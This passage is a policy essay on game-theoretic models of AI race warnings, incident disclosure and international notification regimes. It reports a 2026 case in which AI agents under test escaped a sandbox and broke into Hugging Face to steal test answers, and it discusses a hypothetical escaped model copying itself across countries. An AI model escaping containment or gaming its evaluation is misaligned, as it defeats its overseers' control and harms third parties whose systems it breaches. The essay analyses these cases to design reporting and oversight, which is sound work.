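Most of the models so far treat the inference cost (I), the harm from what a warning reveals to a rival, as a fixed loss to the sender. Recent models of technology races, mostly about AI, derive how the rival responds to what it learns and whether that response makes a disaster more likely.

### Close races and lopsided ones

In a 2023 model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, two states race to deploy a dangerous military technology. Each state has a research capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a state down, so its performance in the race is x − s. The winner uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves both states with a payoff of 0. If the technology works, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − η, where η measures the enmity between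 the two states.

Suppose first that the better performer always wins, η is 0.9 and the leading state has a capability of 1. If each state knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 1/(1 + η), or 0.53, whatever its rival's capability. If capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is the capability gap between the two states divided by η, up to a maximum of 1.

| Rival's capability | Chance of disaster if capabilities are secret | Chance of disaster if they are public |
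|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 47% | 89% |
| 0.7 | 47% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 44% |
| 0.3 | 47% | 22% |
| 0.1 or less | 47% | 0 |

A leader that knows its rival is far behind can be careful and still expect to win. If the two know they are close, either could win by taking slightly more risk, so both keep reducing their precautions until little safety is left. Learning a rival's capability therefore makes the race safer when one side is far ahead and more dangerous when the two are close.

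Luck also matters in real races. In the model, a state whose performance is better by g wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−mg)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, the better performer wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6 and 88 percent if m is 20. Averaged over all pairs of states, public information is riskier only in decisive races between hostile states. In the main simulation, with η at 0.9 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.44, it becomes riskier when m rises above about 6. Below that, cutting corners improves a state's chances too little to make a close race so dangerous.

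Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures and researchers learn what more effort will achieve. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast when its bombs would be ready. On this account, openness about capabilities is safer early in a technology's development than near the end.

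Their historical examples fit the pattern. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted of Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind. The United States built missiles as fast as it could, then discovered in 1961 that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a rival only slightly ahead, and it started the space race. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race. With only one example for each combination of gap and secrecy, these cases illustrate the theory without testing it. Khrushchev's boast was also cheap talk, so it is weak evidence of what verified information would have done.

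*Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) describes a 2026 race model in which faster detection has a similarly mixed effect. If competitors trust each other moderately, somewhat faster detection can prevent an early stop, because each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. Even faster detection makes an early stop possible again. With low trust, the competitors race to disaster in every equilibrium.

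All of this analysis takes the amount of information as given, and Emery-Xu and colleagues leave voluntary disclosure to future research. A safety warning is a harder case than a published capability because the rival has to infer the sender's progress from the fact that it gave a warning.

### Why advanced senders stay silent more often

Ding models that inference for two AI laboratories. One, the sender, tests its newest system and may find verifiable evidence of a hazard, such as an ability to break into widely used software. The sender also knows whether its research is advanced or ordinary. It can publish the evidence, which does not directly show how advanced the research is. Outside defenders then fix the weaknesses, and the rival either keeps to its planned pace or accelerates.

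In the numerical example, tests find a hazard in 20 percent of projects. Of the senders that find one, 70 percent are advanced, compared with 10 percent of those that don't. Publishing has a cost between 0 and 12, with every value equally likely. This cost covers work such as independent checks and removing details that attackers could use. Publishing also brings a reward, b, which combines the sender's benefit from a lower accident risk with any payment or publicity.

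The rival gains 10 by accelerating if the sender is advanced, because there is a lead to catch, and nothing if the sender is ordinary. In either case, accelerating also reduces the rival's payoff by 3, or by 6 if the hazard is real. A warning proves that the hazard is real, but it also suggests that the sender is advanced. The rival therefore gains from accelerating after a warning only if it thinks the sender is more than 60 percent likely to be advanced.

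An advanced sender has a more valuable lead, so it loses 3 when the rival accelerates, while an ordinary sender loses 1. Suppose b is 4. If the rival never accelerated, both kinds of sender would publish a third of the hazards they found. Then 70 percent of warnings would come from advanced senders, and the rival would do better to accelerate. If the rival always accelerated, advanced senders would publish 8 percent of their hazards and ordinary ones 25 percent. Then only 44 percent of warnings would come from advanced senders, too few to make acceleration worthwhile.

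In equilibrium, the rival accelerates after 61 percent of warnings. Advanced senders publish 18 percent of their hazards and ordinary senders 28 percent, so exactly 60 percent of warnings come from advanced senders. If publishing lowers the sender's payoff by 3, an ordinary sender publishes but an advanced sender with the same evidence does not. Wagenhofer's 1990 model also had a sender facing an opponent and a friendlier audience, but its opponent reacted to the news itself, while the rival here reacts to progress it can only guess at.

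Choosing whether to publish a warning also protects senders somewhat. If a law forced every laboratory to publish every hazard, 70 percent of warnings would come from advanced senders, and the rival would accelerate after every warning.

### When a larger reward makes warnings harmful

In the example, a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, because defenders act on it. If the rival accelerates, the chance rises by 4 points. A warning therefore reduces risk on average only if the rival accelerates less than three-quarters of the time.

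| Reward for warning (b) | Advanced senders that warn | Ordinary senders that warn | Chance that a warning accelerates the rival | Change in accident risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (no outside reward) | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 2.475 | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 4 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 4.95 | 23% | 35% | 75% | 0 |
| 7 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |

A larger reward would attract more advanced senders if the rival's behavior stayed the same. But the rival responds by accelerating more often, which drives some of them away, so the advanced share of warnings stays at 60 percent until b reaches 6.6. An observer who counted the warnings and checked their technical quality would think the policy had succeeded and would not notice that the race had sped up. Ding shows that the share would rise slightly if rivals differed in how much they lost by accelerating,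 but more warnings would still go with more acceleration.

Without an outside reward, voluntary warnings always lower the risk of an accident in this model. A sender that gains only by avoiding the accident will warn only if the defenders' work reduces its risk more than the rival's acceleration increases it. The accident would harm both laboratories, so a warning that lowers the sender's risk also lowers everyone else's. If warning brings a subsidy or good publicity, a sender may warn for the reward even if doing so raises the risk.

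Despite the guarantee, senders can still warn too rarely. With b at 0.75, they conceal about 96 percent of the hazards they find because they ignore the harm an accident would do to others. A modest outside reward therefore helps here, and raising b to 2.475 nearly doubles the reduction in risk. If the sender bore enough of the harm itself, any outside reward would make things worse.

When the reward is 1 or less, the all-silent equilibrium described earlier also exists, but Ding considers it implausible. Because an ordinary sender loses less from acceleration, it has more reason to break the silence, so the rival should take an unexpected warning as a sign of ordinary research.

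These changes are all small compared with the overall chance of an accident in the example, which is 3.6 percent without warnings. Ding chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from data.

### A channel the rival cannot see

Suppose the sender can also report to defenders confidentially. A confidential report reaches fewer of them and lowers the chance of an accident by 2 points instead of 3. The sender's reward is 3.75 for a confidential report and 4 for a public one.

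An advanced sender gives up 0.25 by choosing confidentiality and avoids an expected loss of 3 times the chance that the rival accelerates. Public and confidential reporting are equally good for it when that chance is 0.25/3, or about 8 percent. If the rival accelerated more often, every advanced sender would report confidentially. Public warnings would then come only from ordinary senders, and the rival would stop accelerating in response to them. If the rival accelerated less often, every advanced sender that reported would report publicly, and the rival would always accelerate in response.

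| | Public warnings only | With a confidential channel |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced senders that report a hazard | 18% | 31% |
| Ordinary senders that report a hazard | 28% | 33% |
| Chance that a public warning accelerates the rival | 61% | 8% |
| Change in accident risk, in percentage points | −0.024 | −0.159 |

Among senders that report, about a third of the advanced ones use the confidential channel, and all the ordinary ones report publicly. Advanced senders still issue 60 percent of the public warnings. The confidential channel helps mainly because advanced senders who report publicly could switch to it if the rival became more aggressive.

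The calculation assumes that confidential reports never leak. A leak would do more harm than a public warning, because only advanced senders use the confidential channel, so the rival would be certain to accelerate. If the rival had a 20 percent chance of reading a confidential report, advanced senders would tolerate more acceleration before leaving the public channel, and the rival would accelerate after 28 percent of public warnings. At a leak rate of about 52 percent, the confidential channel would be useless.

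### Claude Mythos Preview

Ding starts from a real warning. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing to help defenders patch the affected systems. By warning the public, Anthropic also revealed to competitors that it had built a model capable of finding such vulnerabilities. The chief executive of OpenAI, a competitor, called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

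A week later OpenAI expanded its own programme for giving trusted cybersecurity specialists access to its models. The expansion resembles the response in the game-theoretic model but is weak evidence for it, because the programme had been running since February and public records cannot show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. The risk in the game-theoretic model also comes from rushed research, which is different from giving defenders wider access.

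The announcement also differs from the warnings in the game-theoretic model because Anthropic published summaries of the AI model's test results alongside the warning. Competitors therefore learned about Anthropic's progress directly, so the case cannot show how much they would have inferred from the hazard alone.

There is better evidence that laboratories respond to signs of progress. OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Those rumours concerned a mathematical advance and, unlike a safety warning, included no proof of danger that might have made a rival hold back.

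### Warnings that look like manipulation

The remark about marketing raises a problem that Ding's model omits, because the model assumes the rival believes the hazard is real. A rival that suspects exaggeration has less reason to hold back, so a warning may do little more than reveal the sender's progress. In the numerical example, a rival certain of the hazard accelerates if it thinks the sender is at least 60 percent likely to be advanced. If the rival gives the hazard only an even chance of being real, that threshold falls to 45 percent.

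*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, addresses this doubt. Two laboratories each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A laboratory that selects its evidence to make the danger look worse undermines trust in everything it shares. As noted earlier, a warning is most credible to a rival that can nearly verify it.

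Even credible evidence may not change what the laboratories do. The model contains a trap in which both demand very strong evidence before they act, because each fears losing its place in the race. Suppose a 20 percent chance of disaster would justify a joint safety project, but each laboratory will act only at 50 percent. A warning that convinces both of a 40 percent chance then changes nothing. The sender needs to persuade its rival that the danger is real and that it can slow down without losing the race.

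Together with the 2023 model, this suggests a trade-off. A rival with similar technology is best able to check a warning, but revealing a narrow gap to that rival is also most dangerous. A rival far behind is less likely to start a close race, but it may be unable to tell whether the warning is true. The trade-off would be weaker if the rival could check the hazard without comparable technology, for example by testing its own software for a flaw.

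### Why an accident may not slow a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026; first released in December 2025) argues that a limited AI disaster might not frighten governments into cooperating, as people sometimes hope it would. In the model, two states race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. The first to deploy takes the whole prize if the system is safe, but both states suffer the same catastrophe if it is unsafe.

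Write a for the chance that the system is safe, V for the prize, L for each state's loss in a catastrophe and c for the cost of deployment. The state that deploys first gets

aV − (1 − a)L − c,

and the other gets −(1 − a)L. The advantage of going first is the difference, aV − c. The loss from a catastrophe has dropped out, because a state suffers it whether it leads or follows.

Suppose a is 0.5, V is 100 and c is 10. A limited disaster then leads both states to believe that each would lose 300 in a catastrophe instead of 100.

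| | Deploys first | Lets the rival deploy first | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the disaster | −10 | −50 | 40 |
| After the disaster | −110 | −150 | 40 |

Even before the disaster, each state expects to lose by deploying, but it expects to lose more if its rival deploys first. The disaster changes the payoffs, but each state still chooses to deploy. It can even speed up the race if each state thinks its own engineers are more careful than its rival's. For example, if each state gives its own system a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 percent, the disaster raises the advantage of deploying first from 50 to 70.

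This argument depends on what the states learn. They might learn from a disaster that AGI is less likely to be safe, and the chance of safety remains in the formula. With a prize of 100, however, that chance would have to fall below 10 percent before going first stopped being worthwhile. If the prize were 25, a fall from 50 to 35 percent would be enough.

It also depends on what happens if a state holds back. Tan assumes that the rival deploys anyway, so restraint gives no protection. If restraint by one state could keep both from deploying, each would get 0 and prefer that to losing 10. Tan notes that in a 2025 RAND model, where states choose before the race begins, cooperation is stable when the feared loss exceeds the advantage of going first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, an accident that raised both sides' estimate of the yearly risk could make restraint possible.

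According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause because China would not. He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". A government may say this as a bargaining tactic, but if a rival believes the statement, it has little reason to expect a warning to slow the United States down.

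### When the competitors are states

The 2023 race model and Tan's model are already about states, but Ding's model is about laboratories. Some of its results change when governments take their place, most importantly those about the confidential channel. In Ding's model, the defenders who need the warning are separate from the competitor, but between rival states they may be the same. A government cannot secretly tell its rival's power companies to patch their software if those companies report to the rival's government. The fall from 61 to 8 percent then applies only to warnings meant for others, such as allies, or to fixes that an intermediary can pass on without revealing who found the flaw.

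States also face sanctions and penalties that Ding leaves out. A sanction on a state that warns lowers its net reward. With b at 4, a reaction cost (S) of 2 would halve both the number of warnings and the rate at which they accelerate the rival. In this example, accident risk would then fall by 0.038 points instead of 0.024, because the original reward was too high.

A penalty for silence does the opposite. Suppose a state that hides a hazard loses 3 on average from being found out (dF), and the discovery itself does not provoke the rival. The state then reports as often as if the reward had risen from 4 to 7. Warnings increase by about four-fifths, the rival accelerates after every one, and accident risk rises. Stricter enforcement can therefore fail here by producing more warnings, whereas in the models from 2016 onwards it could fail by producing more silence.

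The guarantee for unrewarded warnings is also less secure, because it holds only if the sender bears the risk of its rival's haste as well as gaining from better defences. A government may issue a warning that raises the total risk if the warning protects its own networks while a rushed foreign system would mostly harm people abroad.

The hazard in Ding's model is a dangerous capability that a laboratory finds in a test, and advanced laboratories find more of them. Some other accidents reveal little about progress. A broken filter in a virus laboratory might just as well be a sign of carelessness. In the numerical example, if only half of the senders with a given kind of accident were advanced, the rival would never accelerate after a warning. With b at 4, both kinds of sender would then report a third of the time. The escape of an engineered virus would reveal more, as would an AI system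 breaking out of its controls by a method nobody had seen before.

The pattern can reverse if the sender's lead is too large to catch. Ding notes that news of progress would then discourage the rival. Suppose the rival gains 10 by accelerating against an ordinary sender and nothing against an advanced one, and the other numbers stay the same, with b at 4. In one equilibrium, the rival accelerates after silence and holds back after a warning. Advanced senders report 58 percent of their hazards and ordinary ones 42 percent, because advanced senders have a more valuable lead to protect by warning.

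For states, this reversal requires a rival that accepts defeat. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states deciding whether to use a technology before they have made it safe. It finds that when two states are only moderately hostile, or the lagging one is not very capable, the laggard may hold back unless it catches up. Tan expects that in a race for AGI, a laggard will deploy an unsafe system in self-defence if it sees that its rival is close to success. Fearon's model of shifting power suggests that the laggard might also attack before the leader finishes. A state that is far ahead might therefore find it safe to warn a rival years before its technology is ready, but dangerous to do so in the final months.

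## What the models imply for an AI notification regime

No treaty like the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents obliges states to warn each other about AI accidents. Existing laws require developers to report to their own authorities. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that by July 2025 only China and the European Union had adopted such requirements for general-purpose AI. The Chinese rules require companies to report illegal content, which leaves out most accidents. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to national regulators. California, New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

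An accident in July 2026 exposed gaps in the American laws. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased, in an environment without internet access. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report this. All three state laws list the same four kinds of reportable incident, and three require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide anything.

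These gaps matter between states too, because a government cannot warn a rival about an accident it has not heard of. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict what state agencies may share. In Jung and Kwon's model of doubtful information, silence is easy to excuse when the sender is unlikely to know anything.

In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado propose a test with eight criteria. The test would trigger an international response before anyone had confirmed harm if an AI system helped someone make weapons of mass destruction, if someone stole a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or if a developer lost control of a model. Near misses could also justify an alert. But the test excludes military uses, so it leaves out the systems that rivals guard most closely.

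The most prominent official plan is Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact" on AI. Andy Burnham wants the G20, whose members include the United States, China and Russia, to agree to it (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will hold the group's presidency in 2027. The compact's four guardrails would be human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. In a transcript published in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham called these principles the start of a conversation and suggested that independent experts might work inside AI laboratories. The plan covers what developers should tell governments and the public, but not yet what governments should tell each other.

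### Making a warning less costly

Suppose that an unreleased model escapes from a state's laboratory and copies itself onto servers in several countries, including a rival's. The reaction cost, S, now comes from foreign bans on the state's AI products. The inference cost, I, comes from the rival learning what the model can do. The help, H, comes mostly from the rival, which can delete the copies on its own servers before they spread back. With the numbers from the cattle example (S = 30, I = 20, H = 15, F = 100), warning is worthwhile once the chance of discovery, d, reaches 0.35.

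| Change to the regime | Warning pays once d reaches |
|---|---|
| None | 0.35 |
| A confidential channel cuts I from 20 to 5 | 0.20 |
| A limit on bans cuts S from 30 to 20 | 0.25 |
| Assistance raises H from 15 to 25 | 0.25 |
| Confidential channel and assistance | 0.10 |
| All three | 0 |

A limit on bans should protect only states that report, because in the outbreak models a state's decision to report depends on the gap between the sanctions that follow a report and those that follow silence. If the limit also protected a state caught hiding an accident, F would fall to 90 and the threshold would rise from 0.25 to 0.28.

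This distinction also helps with the common worry that punitive rules discourage disclosure. A fine for the accident itself raises S and so makes the baseline condition harder to meet, but a fine for hiding it raises F and does not. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a December 2025 meeting of 36 experts, raises this worry. Wei and Heim likewise point out that companies will not volunteer reports to an agency that may fine them.

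Tying assistance to reporting raises H. This choice has the strongest evidence, since more African countries reported meningitis once they had to show cases to get vaccine. In the outbreak models, the WHO could not credibly threaten to withhold aid from an uncooperative country. That difficulty does not arise with an escaped AI model, because a rival cannot delete copies it does not know about.

A confidential channel lowers the inference cost, I, and Ding's model of AI warnings supports such a channel. The gain depends on secrecy. If one confidential report in five leaks, the average inference cost is 8 instead of 5, and the threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.23. If the report also reaches fewer people who can help, so that H falls from 15 to 10, the threshold rises to 0.28.

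When the rival itself has to act, an intermediary could tell it which files to delete without naming the source. The Future Society suggests intermediaries that collect reports from companies and governments and pass them on anonymously. This works better for companies than for states. If only two states can build such a model, the one that receives an anonymous warning knows that the other sent it.

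A notice to a rival should therefore contain little, which also lowers I. This follows from Coe and Vaynman's theory of arms control, in which states reject monitoring that reveals too much. The rival needs to know which systems are at risk and what signs to look for, but not what instructions the model had or how hard it was for its developers to regain control. Arnold and Llerena list both of the latter among the questions a company should answer after the Hugging Face breach, so a government should demand much more information from its own developers than it sends abroad.

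The models suggest that a law could require a company to send a simple notice at first and a full report after it has dealt with the incident. Such a delay would also help between states, because Fearon's account of bargaining implies that a state in trouble has less to hide once the trouble has passed. The short notice gives the rival time to act, and the details can follow in the full report.

Several short notices can together reveal as much as a long one. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that a rival may be able to infer how often a laboratory runs experiments by combining even summary data with satellite images and information on power use and hiring. The rival can also store the data and analyse them later with better AI. An agreement might limit how long each side keeps the other's notices, though neither could easily check that the other had deleted them.

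### Raising the chance of discovery

Independent detection raises d, as in the inspection games, and an accident that leaves the laboratory is already partly visible. Hugging Face itself discovered the attack on its systems and announced it five days before OpenAI disclosed the source. A rival might find an escaped model on its servers without knowing who had built it.

Several weak sources can make up for the lack of a strong one. Suppose that cloud companies, security firms, journalists and others each have an independent one in ten chance of discovering an accident. Four such sources give a d of 0.34, just short of the baseline threshold, and a fifth raises it to 0.41. With the confidential channel, three are enough. Wei and Heim recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people for a similar reason. A study they cite estimated that the US aviation regulator's reporting systems, to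 which at least ten other systems contributed, received reports of 91 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife.

A third party with the right to publish also raises d. In Ge's model of the WHO, that power leads isolated countries to report outbreaks they would otherwise have hidden. An AI agency with the same power would first have to learn of the accident, and states might tell it less if it could publish. The Future Society describes a related problem with national AI safety institutes. Companies voluntarily let them test unreleased models, and would cooperate less if the institutes could also punish them. It may be safer for one body to run the confidential channel and another to hold the power to publish. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely combine learning from accidents with holding people responsible for them, because the two aims favour opposite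 designs.

### Making notices and silence informative

The number of severity levels affects the baseline condition indirectly, through H, because a rival that misreads a warning gives the wrong help. Gomez and Machado propose a five-level scale. In Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk, a government can credibly distinguish five levels by its word alone only if its bias is below 0.025. At the bias of 0.05 used earlier, it can distinguish only three.

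The events that trigger an immediate alert avoid part of this problem. "Someone has stolen the weights" is either true or false, so a state can distort it less easily than a severity score. Other triggers are harder to apply. Arnold and Llerena consider deception notoriously difficult to define, and Gomez and Machado found that officials would struggle to apply some legal thresholds under time pressure. They suggest choosing measurable substitutes before an incident.

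Routine declarations that there is nothing to report may raise F. They also reduce doubt about whether a silent party has something to disclose, and that doubt is what makes silence safer in Dye's and in Jung and Kwon's models. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports from developers partly because these avoid rushed assessments before a product launch. Reports on a fixed schedule might also reveal less than a notice sent just after a test, but urgent dangers cannot wait for the next scheduled report.

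Declarations need a minimum standard of testing behind them. If a company has to report only what a risk assessment finds, and the law does not say what the assessment must include, Arnold and Llerena expect the company to look less carefully or not at all. Dahm and colleagues' model predicts the same response.

### Room for mistakes

All these thresholds assume that the sender is sure an accident has happened. Gomez and Machado want states to act before anyone has confirmed harm, and some of those alarms will be false. Suppose that an alarm is right with probability r. A warning incurs S and I either way, while help and the risk of punishment matter only if the accident is real. The sender then warns if

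r(H + dF) ≥ S + I.

With r at 0.5 and the original numbers, d must be at least 0.85. A confidential channel lowers this threshold to 0.55. If importers also lift most of their bans as soon as a warning proves mistaken, S averages 20 and the threshold falls to 0.35, the same as for a certain accident with no special arrangements. Early warnings may therefore depend more on tolerance for false alarms, which lowers S, than on any other design choice.

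In models of repeated cooperation, false accusations reduce the future value of the regime, V, and therefore the penalty that two states can impose on each other. The five days between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's would have been long enough for a frightened government to blame the wrong country. Daley recommends that states agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and on graduated responses, such as closer inspection or suspended market access. The theory of repeated games supports the agreed definition more than the graduated responses, because in its best equilibria states can often ignore weak evidence.

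### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Although these were discoveries rather than accidents, the companies and the US government faced much the same choice about how much to reveal.

| When | Who learned of the weaknesses | What they learned |
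|---|---|---|
| Before 2 December | The US government | The companies' findings |
| 2 December | The public | Some cryptography in use is affected, with no immediate and widespread threat |
| By 3 December | Britain's cybersecurity agency | The discovery, through classified channels |
| 5 December | The public | The weaknesses are mathematical and do not affect the new US post-quantum standards |

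The NSA, the US agency that makes and breaks codes, issued the first public warning with two other agencies. Neither they nor the companies named the affected algorithms, and the companies also withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. The dates matter because a rival could use them to estimate how fast the companies' models were improving.

Britain, an American ally, confirmed the discovery. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency's chief technology officer called it new and valid but would not identify the algorithms. *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reports that Burnham's office agreed with the American assessment. A rival would give more weight to confirmation from a neutral country, because Britain shares intelligence with the United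 States.

The companies' own behaviour may be more persuasive. They brought their switch to the new standards forward by several years, to the first half of 2027, and would have less reason to do so if the warning were unfounded. Someone who discovered a weakness that allowed a practical attack could also prove it without revealing the method, by decoding a message that a sceptic had encrypted. This would not work if the weakness were only theoretical.

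Rivals still learned that AI models can find such weaknesses and that two companies had done so separately, which suggests that a third could too. They also learned where not to look. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) adds that the NSA told operators of sensitive networks to remove several encryption methods and suggested a larger version of RSA, a widely used algorithm, as a stopgap. The NSA did not say that any method on the list was broken, and none was approved for national security systems anyway, so the list is a weak clue.

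A warning can help a rival even if it omits the method. Suppose the rival is considering ten algorithms and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that exactly one has a weakness its AI could find. Investigating one algorithm takes 5 units of effort, and success is worth 100 units. Each algorithm has a 2 percent chance of being the weak one, so investigating it is worth 2 units on average and the rival doesn't search. Once the rival hears that a weakness exists, the chance for each rises to 10 percent and the average value to 10 units, which makes a search worthwhile. If, to reassure the public, the warning also lists five of the algorithms as safe, the rival can limit its search to the other five, each of which now has a 20 percent chance of being the weak one.

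The government's vague warning also caused confusion at home. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes speculation that the algorithms behind online banking were badly compromised or would soon fail. Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on some post-quantum algorithms two days before the warning, and many people confused this attack with the secret weaknesses. Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, thought the government was contradicting itself, because the agencies saw no immediate threat while the NSA called for faster action. The two messages were compatible, because the NSA was mainly addressing the most sensitive government networks. A notice that gives a severity level and identifies who it applies to would prevent some of this confusion without naming an algorithm.

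### Where the models conflict

Rewards increase reporting, but in Ding's model large ones can also speed up the rival and raise the risk of an accident. Help in containing the accident is a safer reward than money or prestige, because it gives the sender no reason to issue a warning that raises its own risk. Rewards are also safer for accidents that reveal little about progress, such as a misconfigured test environment, than for the discovery of a dangerous new ability.

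Better monitoring raises the chance of detection, d, but can expose secrets. Once monitors have seen some of what a warning would reveal, a state loses less by reporting its accidents. But a state that lets monitors in gives up those secrets even if it never has an accident, so fewer states will join.

Daley describes how this can get worse over time. A state that fears spying restricts what monitors may see. The restrictions leave doubts about whether the state is complying, and its rival's politicians use these doubts to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy, meaning that the monitored state can check what the monitors collected and kept. Researchers have reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work against a hostile government.

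### Whether rivals would join

Daley thinks a reciprocal agreement between the United States and China to declare large AI training runs is plausible only if both sides expect development to continue, neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and each stands to lose more from being surprised than it gains by concealment. A state that expects a decisive lead has little reason to take part, though the trailing state might welcome the agreement.

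The same problem can arise with accident reports, because the leader probably has more to report. Suppose the leader has three reportable accidents for each one of the follower's, and each report is worth 50 to the state that receives it. The table compares a regime in which both states report all their accidents with one in which neither reports any, leaving aside the risk of discovery.

| Net cost of each report to its sender | Leader's gain | Follower's gain |
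|---|---|---|
| 35 (baseline) | −55 | 115 |
| 20 (confidential channel) | −10 | 130 |
| 10 (confidential channel and assistance) | 20 | 140 |

In the first two rows, the follower gains more than the leader loses, so it could pay the leader to join. Ding's model suggests a fixed payment for membership, because paying for each report would encourage warnings that speed up the race.

The usual reply to sceptics is that some accidents would harm everyone. Suppose the escaped model would do damage of 200 if it spread back to the country that built it, and the rival's quick action would lower the chance of this from 30 percent to 10 percent. The rival's help is then worth 40 instead of 15. The net loss from a report falls from 35 to 10 even without a confidential channel, and the leader gains by joining.

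The shared loss gives a state reason to warn its rival if the rival can stop the damage once it knows. Shared harm is therefore a good reason to report an escaped model, much as it was for the superpowers to promise in 1971 to report a possible nuclear detonation. It is a much weaker reason to tell a rival that one's next model looks dangerous, unless the rival would slow down in response. Tan's race model seems to conflict with this reply, but the shared loss doesn't affect the decision in that model because the rival deploys its system whatever the other state does.

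Shared harm may also be too small to affect the decision to report near the end of a race. If a notice would reveal enough to lose the sender a decisive lead worth 200, the net loss from reporting is 190 even with help worth 40, and a penalty of 100 would not make reporting the better choice even if discovery were certain. Negotiations are therefore more likely to succeed while neither side is sure of winning. Some of the technical work can begin before governments agree on anything. For the treaty banning all nuclear tests, a group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas for the verification system. AI is changing too fast for that timetable, so Daley suggests short rounds of joint testing, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises, to find out what each monitoring method detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning.
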